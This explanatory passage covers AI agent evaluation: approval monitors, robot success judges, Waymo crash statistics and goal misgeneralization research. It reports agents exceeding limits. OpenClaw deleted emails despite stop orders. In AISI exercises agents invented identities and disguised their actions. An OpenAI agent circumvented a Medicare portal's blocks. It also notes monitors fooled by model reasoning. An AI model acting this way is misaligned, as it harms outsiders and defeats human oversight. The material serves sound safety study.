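Ye and Tan compared two groups of agents on 70 programming problems. One group had a budget of 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, while the other had six rounds and no token limit. The tighter limits reduced average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461 and the number of solved problems from 42 to 37. The drop in solved problems was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. The average limited run used only 7% of its token budget, so most of the reduction in tokens probably came from the cap on rounds and from telling the agents about their budget.

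These limits can't prevent a single call from exceeding the budget, because the software receives the token count only after the call returns. In another experiment, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 before the monitor halted it. Token counts also don't show what the agent did, and deleting a mailbox may take very few tokens. Halting an agent can itself cause harm. An agent that stops halfway through moving a meeting may leave the attendees with two invitations or none.

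### People as monitors

When no program can decide whether an action is acceptable, the software can ask the user. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well this works with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated agent through the same 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went too far.

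| Who decided | Participants | Average prompts | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant approved or denied every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The participant set rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. They chose "ask" in 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions the agent referred to them. After correction for multiple comparisons, writing rules still differed significantly from approving every action, but no longer from model review. Yan added participants to the rules group after the random assignment, though the original random sample gave a similar result.

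Detection wasn't the problem. The reviewing model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

An action may still be overreach after the user approves it, because users sometimes approve actions they had earlier ruled out. Yan asked participants about some of the actions beforehand. In the rules group, 56 prompts concerned overreaching actions that the participant had said the agent should never take, and participants approved 24 of them. They may have been less careful than usual, since the day was simulated and none of their own money or data was at risk. Approval does seem sufficient for a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which at least 84% of participants in every group allowed.

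Approval also works only if the software waits for it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. It trashed and archived hundreds of them, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. She used her phone to tell it repeatedly to stop, but it continued until she ran to her computer and killed the processes.

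Yue had used the same workflow on a small test inbox for weeks. She said her real inbox was so large that the software had to compress the agent's working context, and her instruction got lost. But the cause isn't certain. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find and didn't know whether she had missed one.

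The agent later told her that it remembered her instruction and had violated it. That is weak evidence against her explanation, because she had just repeated the instruction in her question. The agent also said it had saved a new rule to its memory file, but that rule, like her instruction, is only text for the model to read. A monitor outside the model could reject every deletion that lacks a recorded approval, regardless of what has dropped out of the model's context.

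### Repairing the damage

When prevention fails, someone has to repair as much of the harm as possible. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues studied which repairs people prefer and whether agents can learn to choose them (*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, 2026). In one of their scenarios, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a company's public chat channel. To limit the harm, it deletes the message, checks who has access to the file, shares it in the right channel and tells the people concerned.

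The researchers collected 1,130 comparisons between written repair plans. Annotators rated each plan on eight qualities, including speed, focus, side harms and respect for the user's choices, and then picked the better of the two. They tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted repairs to thorough ones, though their priorities varied with the situation. For example, communication mattered more in cases involving mental health support.

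Li and colleagues then trained a small model on these choices and had it select one of ten plans for each of 50 computer tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the chosen plan. From human comparisons of the finished repairs, they estimated that people would prefer these repairs 67% of the time over those Sonnet 4.5 made on its own. The estimate was 61% when GPT-4.1 chose the plan using the eight qualities as a rubric. Sonnet 4.5 on its own did not choose among ten plans, so some of the improvement may have come from comparing plans rather than from the learned preferences.

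On 130 pairs of plans that two annotators rated, agreement about which repair was better was only slightly above chance (κ = 0.15). Li and colleagues interpret this as real disagreement about what matters in a repair. If they are right, a model of average preferences will often choose a repair that a particular user wouldn't want.

The study assumed that the harm had already been detected, so it didn't test whether agents notice their own mistakes. It also measured which of two repairs people preferred, but even the better one can leave much of the damage in place. For example, colleagues may have opened the spreadsheet before the agent deletes the message containing it.

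## Robots and vehicles: outcomes in the physical world

Physical harm is frequently permanent. An office agent that deletes the wrong file can often restore a copy, but if a robot arm drops a blood sample, the patient has to give another one. Physical outcomes are also harder to check. The test in the calendar example looked up a record, whereas a robot's checker has to estimate from cameras and other sensors whether a peg is in its hole.

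Nobody can restore a robot's starting state exactly between attempts. Someone may put the cup back a centimetre from where it was, the light changes and the gripper wears a little. Some results also arrive late. A half-tightened screw, for example, may hold for a week before it gives way. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, counts a crash as causing serious injury only if a police report confirms it, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report before publishing its figures.

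### Signal temporal logic and robustness

Linear temporal logic deals with statements that are true or false, so the hospital robot either kept its rule about the ward or broke it. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) deals with measured quantities that change over time, such as distance and speed. Its basic terms are inequalities, such as d ≥ 0.5, where d is an arm's distance from a person in metres, and its operators have time limits. G[0,3] (d ≥ 0.5) is true if the inequality holds at every moment from 0 to 3 seconds, and F[0,3] (d ≥ 0.5) is true if it holds at some moment in that period.

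An STL formula also has a *robustness* value, ρ, which is positive if the run meets the formula and negative if the run violates it. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) describes it as approximately how far one could shift the signal before the verdict changed. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) and *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) give the rules for calculating it:

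- **Inequalities:** ρ(v ≥ c) = v − c, and ρ(v ≤ c) = c − v.
- **Not:** ρ(¬φ) = −ρ(φ).
- **And, or:** "and" takes the smaller of the two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- **Always, eventually:** G takes the smallest value in its time interval, and F takes the largest.

Suppose an arm must always stay 0.5 m from a person and must also bring a cup to within 0.02 m of a mark at some point in 3 seconds. If e is the cup's distance from the mark, the formula is

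G[0,3] (d ≥ 0.5) ∧ F[0,3] (e ≤ 0.02)

The sensors take a reading every second:

| Time | Distance to person, d | d − 0.5 | Cup's distance from mark, e | 0.02 − e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.90 m | 0.40 | 0.40 m | −0.38 |
| 1 s | 0.60 m | 0.10 | 0.20 m | −0.18 |
| 2 s | 0.45 m | −0.05 | 0.05 m | −0.03 |
| 3 s | 0.70 m | 0.20 | 0.01 m | 0.01 |

The distance rule has a robustness of −0.05, the smallest value in its column, and the cup rule has 0.01, the largest in its column. The run's robustness is the smaller of the two, −0.05, so the run fails by 5 cm even though the cup reached its mark.

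This number reflects only the worst moment, so an arm that hovered 0.45 m from the person for all 3 seconds would get the same −0.05. A rule with a tight tolerance can also limit the overall score. The cup rule can never contribute more than 0.02, so a run that meets both rules scores at most 0.02 whether the arm stayed 0.6 m or 2 m from the person. An engineer who wants a robot to maximize robustness has to rescale such terms first.

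Robustness is useful when sensors are imperfect because an engineer can compare it with the sensor error. If each distance reading could be off by 0.1 m, the true value for the distance rule lies between −0.15 and 0.05, so the arm may or may not have broken the rule. A measured value of 0.2 would show that the arm followed the rule when the sensors took their readings, but not in between. If the arm and the person can approach each other at 1 m/s, the distance could fall by up to 0.5 m and recover between two identical readings a second apart.

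### Deciding whether the robot succeeded

A program can read an object's exact position in a simulator, but in a laboratory, people often decide whether an attempt succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) describes one project in which an operator on site scores each attempt as successful, suboptimal or failed, and another in which a central committee verifies every performance. Human judging takes a lot of labor when a single experiment produces thousands of attempts.

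Sensors can make some outcomes easier to check. A scale under the target position can register that a cup has arrived, and a force sensor in the robot's wrist can help show whether a peg has gone into its hole. But someone has to install and calibrate these sensors for each task, so researchers increasingly give a video of the attempt and the robot's instruction to a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, and ask it whether the robot succeeded. The model's answer may serve as a test result or a training reward, or trigger another attempt.

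Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 of these models on 2,197 attempts, mostly by real robots, from 14 public sources. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model recognizes. A model that always answers "success" scores 0.5. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. Models did well when they could judge the outcome from which object had moved, but scored close to chance when it depended on contact. None scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where a peg may stop just short of its hole.

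The researchers read Gemma-4-31B's reasoning and found that it tended to treat ambiguous evidence as success, which produces false passes. More reasoning didn't help. Cropping the image to the area that showed the outcome raised Gemini's average from 0.773 to 0.797, but while it corrected 223 wrong verdicts, it also made 160 correct ones wrong. The tests left out the largest current models, which might do better, and none of the models received the force or audio recordings that four of the sources contain.

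Like the judges of web tasks, these detectors can do much worse on a new set of recordings. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) reports state-of-the-art results on three real-world benchmarks for a detector trained on artificially generated failures. Across the FailBench sources, that detector averaged 0.63, below GPT-4o's 0.69, although GPT-4o had no robotics training. GPT-4o had scored 0.89 on a single robot dataset in an earlier study that Navasardyan and colleagues cite. They could compare five specialized detectors with the models those detectors were built from, and all five detectors did worse.

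Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, found a milder version of this with a model trained on 52,598 recordings. The model reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 new attempts by the same type of robot. On 459 attempts from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, it had an 89.0% chance of rating a random success above a random failure, compared with 90.0% before the extra training.

### Comparing robots without identical tests

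Nobody can reset a physical scene exactly, so one option is to give two robots nearly the same scene and judge which did better. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) describes a network of evaluators at seven academic institutions who did this with seven general-purpose policies on the same type of robot arm. They compared the policies in pairs, without knowing which was which, in more than 600 episodes. The institutions could use different tasks and scenes because each comparison took place within one laboratory.

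The researchers found that this method ranked the policies more accurately than conventional tests in one location, and it covers a wider range of conditions. But a ranking doesn't show how often the best policy succeeds, which a hospital choosing a delivery robot would also need to know.

### What a run of successes shows

Estimating a success rate takes more trials than robotics researchers usually run. Navasardyan and colleagues cite work showing that evaluators typically compare policies on 20 to 30 real-world trials, which is too few to tell the policies apart with confidence. If one policy succeeds in 18 of 25 trials and another in 14, the difference could easily be due to chance.

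Rare failures are a bigger problem, because a short test may not contain any. Suppose a robot fails with probability p on each run, independently of the others. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, we can rule out only the values of p that make this chance smaller than 0.05. The largest remaining value is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 clean runs, the failure rate could still be 3%. For a hospital robot that makes 200 deliveries a day, that would be six failures a day. Bringing the bound down to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, and a single failure raises it from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

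Test results predict later performance only if later runs resemble the tested ones. A hundred deliveries along an empty corridor are weak evidence of how a robot will perform in a crowded one, and a software update can make the earlier runs irrelevant.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) describes a paper by Kalra and colleagues that used the human rate of fatal crashes as the bound an autonomous vehicle should meet. If that rate were one per 100 million miles, a round number for illustration, a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it was no worse than human drivers.

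### Operating conditions and harm without a fault

Those miles are evidence only about the conditions in which the fleet drove them. Waymo's figures, for example, come from cities with little or no snow, so they don't show how its vehicles would handle it. A vehicle's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions its developer designed the automated system to work in, including the area, types of road, speeds, weather and time of day. The vehicle must also be able to detect when it is leaving that domain, for example because of fog, and stop safely.

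A vehicle can cause harm in the conditions it was designed for even if every part works. Suppose a camera takes a sharp picture of a white lorry against a bright sky, and the software classifies the lorry as sky. A search for broken components would not find the cause.

The international standard ISO 21448 covers such cases under the name *safety of the intended functionality*, which it defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by inadequacies in the intended function or its implementation. The inadequacy can be in the specification, such as a missing rule for flooded roads, or in performance, as with the lorry. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse. A companion standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems.

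ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Engineers can redesign the system to handle known hazards or exclude them from the operational design domain, but they have to discover unknown ones first. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) found several unknown hazards in Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, through simulation and track tests. The system had 6 of the 14 competencies tested and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. These results don't apply to commercial robotaxis, but they show how much a third party can find before a system reaches public roads.

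### Waymo's crashes and the human benchmark

Waymo's taxis have driven far enough for researchers to compare their actual outcomes with those of human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, covers 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles driven through June 2026 and publishes the results on its website.

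The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. The researchers included only passenger vehicles, left out freeways, and gave more weight to areas where Waymo drives more. They also raised the injury crash rate for human drivers, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported.

The comparison counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human count, but a collision between a human driver and a robotaxi adds only one to Waymo's. Nationally, human drivers have about 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so comparing Waymo's figure with the crash rate would make its record look almost twice as bad.

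| Outcome, whoever was at fault | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The adjustment for unreported crashes affects only the first row. Without it, the human injury rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%. Waymo's advantage therefore doesn't depend on the adjustment, although its size does.

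The last row rests on very few events. Waymo's percentages imply about 3 serious crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. That is strong evidence that the fleet as a whole has fewer serious crashes than the benchmark predicts, but not that this holds in every city. In Los Angeles, Waymo had no serious crashes in 67.1 million miles, so the 3/n bound on its rate is 0.045 per million miles, well under the human rate of 0.15. Waymo also had none in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, which its website lists as a 100% reduction. But the bound there is 0.35, higher than the human rate of 0.22, so the Atlanta record alone can't show that Waymo has fewer serious crashes there.

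Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison.

### Checks and criticism from outside

Waymo chose the methods, supplied the crash reports and wrote the study, so outside checks matter. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by car insurers, carried out one such check. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compares about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same four cities.

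Companies have to report minor scrapes that a human driver would ignore. IIHS researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles and judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of them to the police. Waymo's driverless vehicles accounted for 64 of these, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

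Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin result means little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the overall human rate, drivers would average about two crashes over that distance.

IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Companies aren't required to publish their miles and most don't, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for the other operators. The study also excludes freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

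Another criticism is that robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint covering several operators, compared 167 driverless crashes with crashes involving human drivers. Someone was injured in 28.1% of the driverless crashes and 65.6% of the human ones. Counting only occupied driverless vehicles raised the first figure to 43.8%, which closes about 42% of the gap. These percentages measure how often a crash injures someone, not how often crashes occur. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars. It also says that its airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied, and that crashes with an airbag deployment fell by about as much as crashes with an injury.

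The benchmark also includes people who drive drunk or in old cars. Waymo has no mileage data for sober drivers alone, but a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles compared its taxis with newer human-driven cars. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than those cars and 92% fewer than the overall driving population. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the gap between Waymo and human drivers.

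Jang also found reasons to be careful with the crash reports. In 791 crashes, only the automated vehicle needed a tow, while the other party's vehicle needed one in 159. Operators tow a vehicle that can't resume driving itself even if the damage is slight, so towing is a poor measure of crash severity for these fleets. The written descriptions are also a weak source because the operators write them. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one in 26 crashes, but a language model that read only the descriptions identified 7 of them.

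These comparisons all omit harm that occurs without a collision. If a robotaxi stops in the road and delays an ambulance, the delay doesn't appear in the crash figures.

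## Why a learned plan can pass tests and pursue another goal

A robot may handle conditions that differ from its training and still drive to the wrong place. This can happen even if the designer wrote the right goal and every check in training was correct, because training does not copy the written goal into the agent.

### Programmed and learned planners

A programmed route planner for the hospital robot has a map, a destination and a penalty for each step. It adds up the penalties along possible routes and picks the route with the lowest total. If the robot goes to the laundry instead of the pharmacy, an engineer can read the code to find out which destination the planner was using and how it searched.

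A trained neural network has no such line of code. Its behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values, called weights, which training changes to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward function therefore shapes the network only through the situations that came up in training.

The finished network may react only to what its camera shows, turning left wherever left turns scored well in training. Or it may have a learned plan, comparing possible routes before it moves. Hubinger and colleagues examined that possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call the learning algorithm the *base optimizer* because it searches for weights that score well. If the resulting network also runs a search, they call it a *mesa-optimizer*. Its search has its own objective, and *inner alignment* is the problem of getting that objective right.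 Not every trained network is an optimizer in this sense. Training searches for weights that give an image classifier few errors, but the classifier itself generally doesn't search for anything.

An agent can pursue the wrong goal without running an internal search for ways to reach it. A set of learned reflexes that always leads to the wrong outcome is just as bad as a plan to get there. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that pursue the wrong goal, but states that it does not show mesa-optimization, which would require such a search.

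### Two goals with the same record

Suppose the pharmacy was at the end of the corridor in every training run. "Go to the pharmacy" and "go to the end of the corridor" then recommend the same action at every step. If A and B are the two goals and D is the record of training, Bayes' rule gives

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | B)]

An agent pursuing either goal would have produced the same record, so the last fraction is 1 and successful runs do not change the odds, however many there are. The starting odds depend on which goals the training method tends to produce. Langosco and colleagues expect it to favour goals that are easier to learn, for example because they depend on simpler features or provide reward more often along the way.

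The designer cannot tell from the robot's behaviour what goal the robot is pursuing. This is the reverse of the problem with the lava-free training map, where the written reward gave the robot no information about its designer's preferences about lava.

A single run with the pharmacy halfway down the corridor does provide evidence, because the two goals now call for different actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls such test cases *distinguishing* levels. In two of its three games, agents scored well on non-distinguishing levels under every training method and every mix of training levels, so those scores could not show which agents had learned the wrong goal. It also scored the agents on the goal they were suspected of pursuing, although it never used that goal in training. Comparing the two scores on distinguishing levels helps separate a wrong goal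 from plain incompetence:

| Score on the intended goal | Score on the other goal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The agent learned the intended goal, at least for cases like these |
| Low | High | The agent is competent but pursues the other goal |
| Low | Low | The agent can't cope with the new situation |

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player starts at the far left, avoids obstacles and collects a coin at the far right. Only the coin earns a reward. Researchers can generate as many different levels as they want, and with enough training an agent can play nearly all of them well.

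Langosco and colleagues trained agents on the game with the coin in its usual place, then moved it to random places the agents could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout, but during training it had not distinguished between getting the coin and going right.

A tester who looked only at how often the agent got the coin could easily miss this. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels, and the agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of them. But the coin is often on the way, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have gained the extra 3.63 percentage points just by being better at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that couldn't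 see it would have, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

If an agent that pursues the coin would get it in 95% of the changed levels, and one that ignores it would get it in 55.5%, then each coin collected multiplies the odds that the agent is pursuing the coin by 0.95/0.555, or about 1.7. Each coin missed divides those odds by 0.445/0.05, or about 9, so one miss slightly outweighs four successes.

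When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more often, and more randomization helped further. The original levels had varied only in their layout and obstacles. In another game, a mouse that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to the same corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues also trained the mouse with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and it kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

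The CoinRun results could mean that the agent had learned to go right, but it might also have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it and kept going all 114 times it got there. The training method also used a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference. The agent and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

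Sometimes the intended goal is unclear. One agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. That is a mistake if the designer cared about lines, but nothing in training had determined whether colour or shape mattered.

### A definition based on behaviour

Both CoinRun goals are easy to describe, which makes the failure easy to recognize. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, offer a definition for other systems as well. A model misgeneralizes its goal if three things are true in the new situation:

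- It has the capabilities it would need to achieve the intended goal.
- Its behaviour doesn't fit the intended goal.
- Its behaviour does fit some other goal.

The researchers count a model as capable of a task if a small amount of further training or a suitable prompt would make it do the task well. The test is provisional, but it excludes agents that merely break down. In their main example, an agent learns to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot skilfully and kept losing points, although it could observe the losses.

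Standing still would have scored about zero, so the agent's skill made the result worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a similar point about agents that plan with a learned model of the world. A more accurate model normally helps, but if the agent is wrong about what is valuable, a more accurate model makes it better at pursuing the wrong thing.

Two other examples from Shah and colleagues seem especially relevant to office agents. In the first, an agent collected apples while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields for protection. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters early, then kept collecting shields it no longer needed at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes didn't have this problem. Short tests can miss a wrong goal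 that shows up only after the agent has completed the first part of its job.

The second involved Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The researchers gave it ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, each with two unknowns that the model had to ask about. When it was then given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. The examples fitted both "ask for what you need" and "always ask something". A benchmark of only ambiguous requests would have the same weakness, because an agent that asks a question every time would get a perfect score.

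### When a step replaces the goal

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where it needed keys to open chests, and rewarded it only for opening chests. These mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so looking for keys was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless.

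Researchers have also looked for this problem in language-model agents, which receive their goal in words. They call it *goal drift* when an agent gradually departs from the goal in its instructions during a run. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of drift in a simulated stock market, sorts the stocks into those that suit the agent's assigned goal and those that suit a competing one. An agent drifts if it buys stocks that suit the competing goal. In some runs the agent first pursues a temporary goal, and it can then also drift by failing to sell the stocks it bought for that goal. These unsold stocks are the language-model counterpart of the useless keys.

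*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested recent models in a similar simulation, where their goal was to maximize a fictional hedge fund's profits. Most kept to the goal even under pressure to abandon it. But when they started with the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often continued in the same direction. An agent that passes a test from a clean start may therefore fail when it takes over a half-finished job. Such jobs are routine where agents hand work to one another.

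### The AI Security Institute's July 2026 runs

An agent can also pursue the right final goal through steps that nobody would have approved. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran 122 trials of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. The agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), in 10 of the trials, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations on the internet.

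Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most were part of one agent's sustained attempt to get harmful code into a public software project, in which it invented identities to pressure the code's reviewer. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. Some later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent, and their rates don't reliably show how often this would happen elsewhere.

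AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. In a statement reported by Financial Express, Anthropic said the instructions did not specifically restrict how the agents could use the internet. OpenAI (2026) said the same, but also reported that the instructions identified the networks to attack and named several systems as off limits. Whether the agents broke a rule depends on whether the instructions put everything outside the target networks off limits, or only the systems they named. If only the named systems were off limits, the specification failed to cover the rest of the internet.

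AISI acknowledges that the missing instruction was one cause and lists others. The agents were persistent, the task was hard, and nobody had built a monitor to watch the exercise live. In some runs, faulty instructions also led agents to believe they could not solve the task without going outside it. These faults can't be the whole explanation, because in other runs the agent behaved the same way when it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended. AISI says it isn't yet certain when the agents understood that their actions were real.

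Whether a clearer instruction would have stopped them seems to depend on the model, based on experiments on similar incidents. Anthropic (2026) investigated four cases, separate from AISI's, in which its models had broken into real systems during exercises that were supposed to be simulated. It restarted three of the recorded runs partway through with edited evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Clearer evidence that the systems were real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous.

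Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task. That fits a less dramatic version of the identification problem. If everything an agent can reach in its training exercises belongs to the exercise, "get the data" and "get the data without harming outsiders" lead to the same actions, so success can't show which goal the agent has learned. Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of behaviour this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real and no solution within its scope, which would have distinguished the two goals. This explanation remains a hypothesis because Anthropic could not trace the behaviour to a single root in training.

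The company has since built such a test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Before doing so, the newer models always stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The 30% is hard to interpret because an agent that does harm only in simulations would behave the same way in this test as one that would do harm anywhere. Incidents of this severity appear to be rare. A search of about 481 million records of Anthropic's models at work found only the four, though Claude reviewed only the records that showed signs of internet access.

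### The Australian portal

Unlike the agents in the AISI exercises, which were asked to attack something, an OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending when it got into non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's health insurance scheme, on June 18, 2026. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had found a way around the portal's blocks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. He also said there was no evidence that it had accessed anyone's personal information. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its models had been trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend".

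Checking the answer would not help here, because a spending figure can be correct wherever the agent found it. A person doing the same research would normally treat a block as a reason to stop or ask. If an agent's training rewarded it for finding answers and seldom included blocks it should respect, that training did little to teach it the difference between a block and an ordinary technical obstacle. This explanation is speculative in this case. The Australian government was still investigating in late September, and it was unclear whether the agent had been in a test.

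OpenAI told the government almost three months later, on September 10, by emailing a public inbox. The government's systems had not detected the breach. People affected by the steps in an agent's plan may therefore not know about them, even when the developer has a record.

### If an agent's goal is only a summary

Some researchers think it is misleading to talk about what these agents want. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute on AISI's runs: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She sees this as the old problem of systems finding shortcuts, and worries that calling an agent rogue obscures the decisions of the people who set it up. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, replies that models from several developers have now chosen unauthorized routes,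 even though the developers have strong financial reasons to prevent it. Mitchell's remark fits the cybersecurity exercises better than the Australian case, where the task was research.

A sceptic can go further and say that "the agent's goal is to go right" is only shorthand for "the agent goes right", and that there may be nothing inside the network that corresponds to a goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues instead for analysing goals that networks represent internally, either as an explicit estimate of reward or as something that plays a similar part. CoinRun gives some support to each side, because the critic contained an estimate of reward but the agent walked straight past the point where that estimate was highest.

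Whether the model represents or desires a goal matters little for testing. The definition used by Shah and colleagues requires only that the model's behaviour fit a goal, so it is compatible with the sceptic's view. But the sceptic can't infer "it gets coins" from "it always got the coin". If a goal is a summary of behaviour, it covers only the kinds of situation in which that behaviour was observed, so testers still have to separate the coin from the end of the level.

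One can also measure how good a summary is. Langosco and colleagues did so in a small grid world by calculating how probable a path was if the agent was heading for a particular square, and how probable it was if the agent was following an arbitrary rule. A path to the target's former square had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, while a path that got stuck when the starting point changed had about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments, but attributing a goal is still useful there if it predicts what the agent will do next better than a description without one. "Go right" predicted that the agent would pass through the permeable wall, while "go to the wall" predicted that it wouldn't.

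*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats goal generalisation as a forecasting problem: predicting how an agent will behave in unfamiliar environments from the way it was trained. It studies agents from over 100 training procedures, each in more than 250 such environments. These forecasts can be right or wrong whether or not the agent has an internal goal.

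The sceptic's caution is most useful when the evidence is the agent's own account. In July, Anthropic reported that its models seemed to have attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation, as they had repeatedly written in their reasoning. It later concluded that those statements alone did not justify such strong claims. When the researchers showed Mythos 5 the same results one at a time, without the earlier part of the run, it was much more likely to recognize that a system was real. A monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the incident because it also accepted that reasoning.

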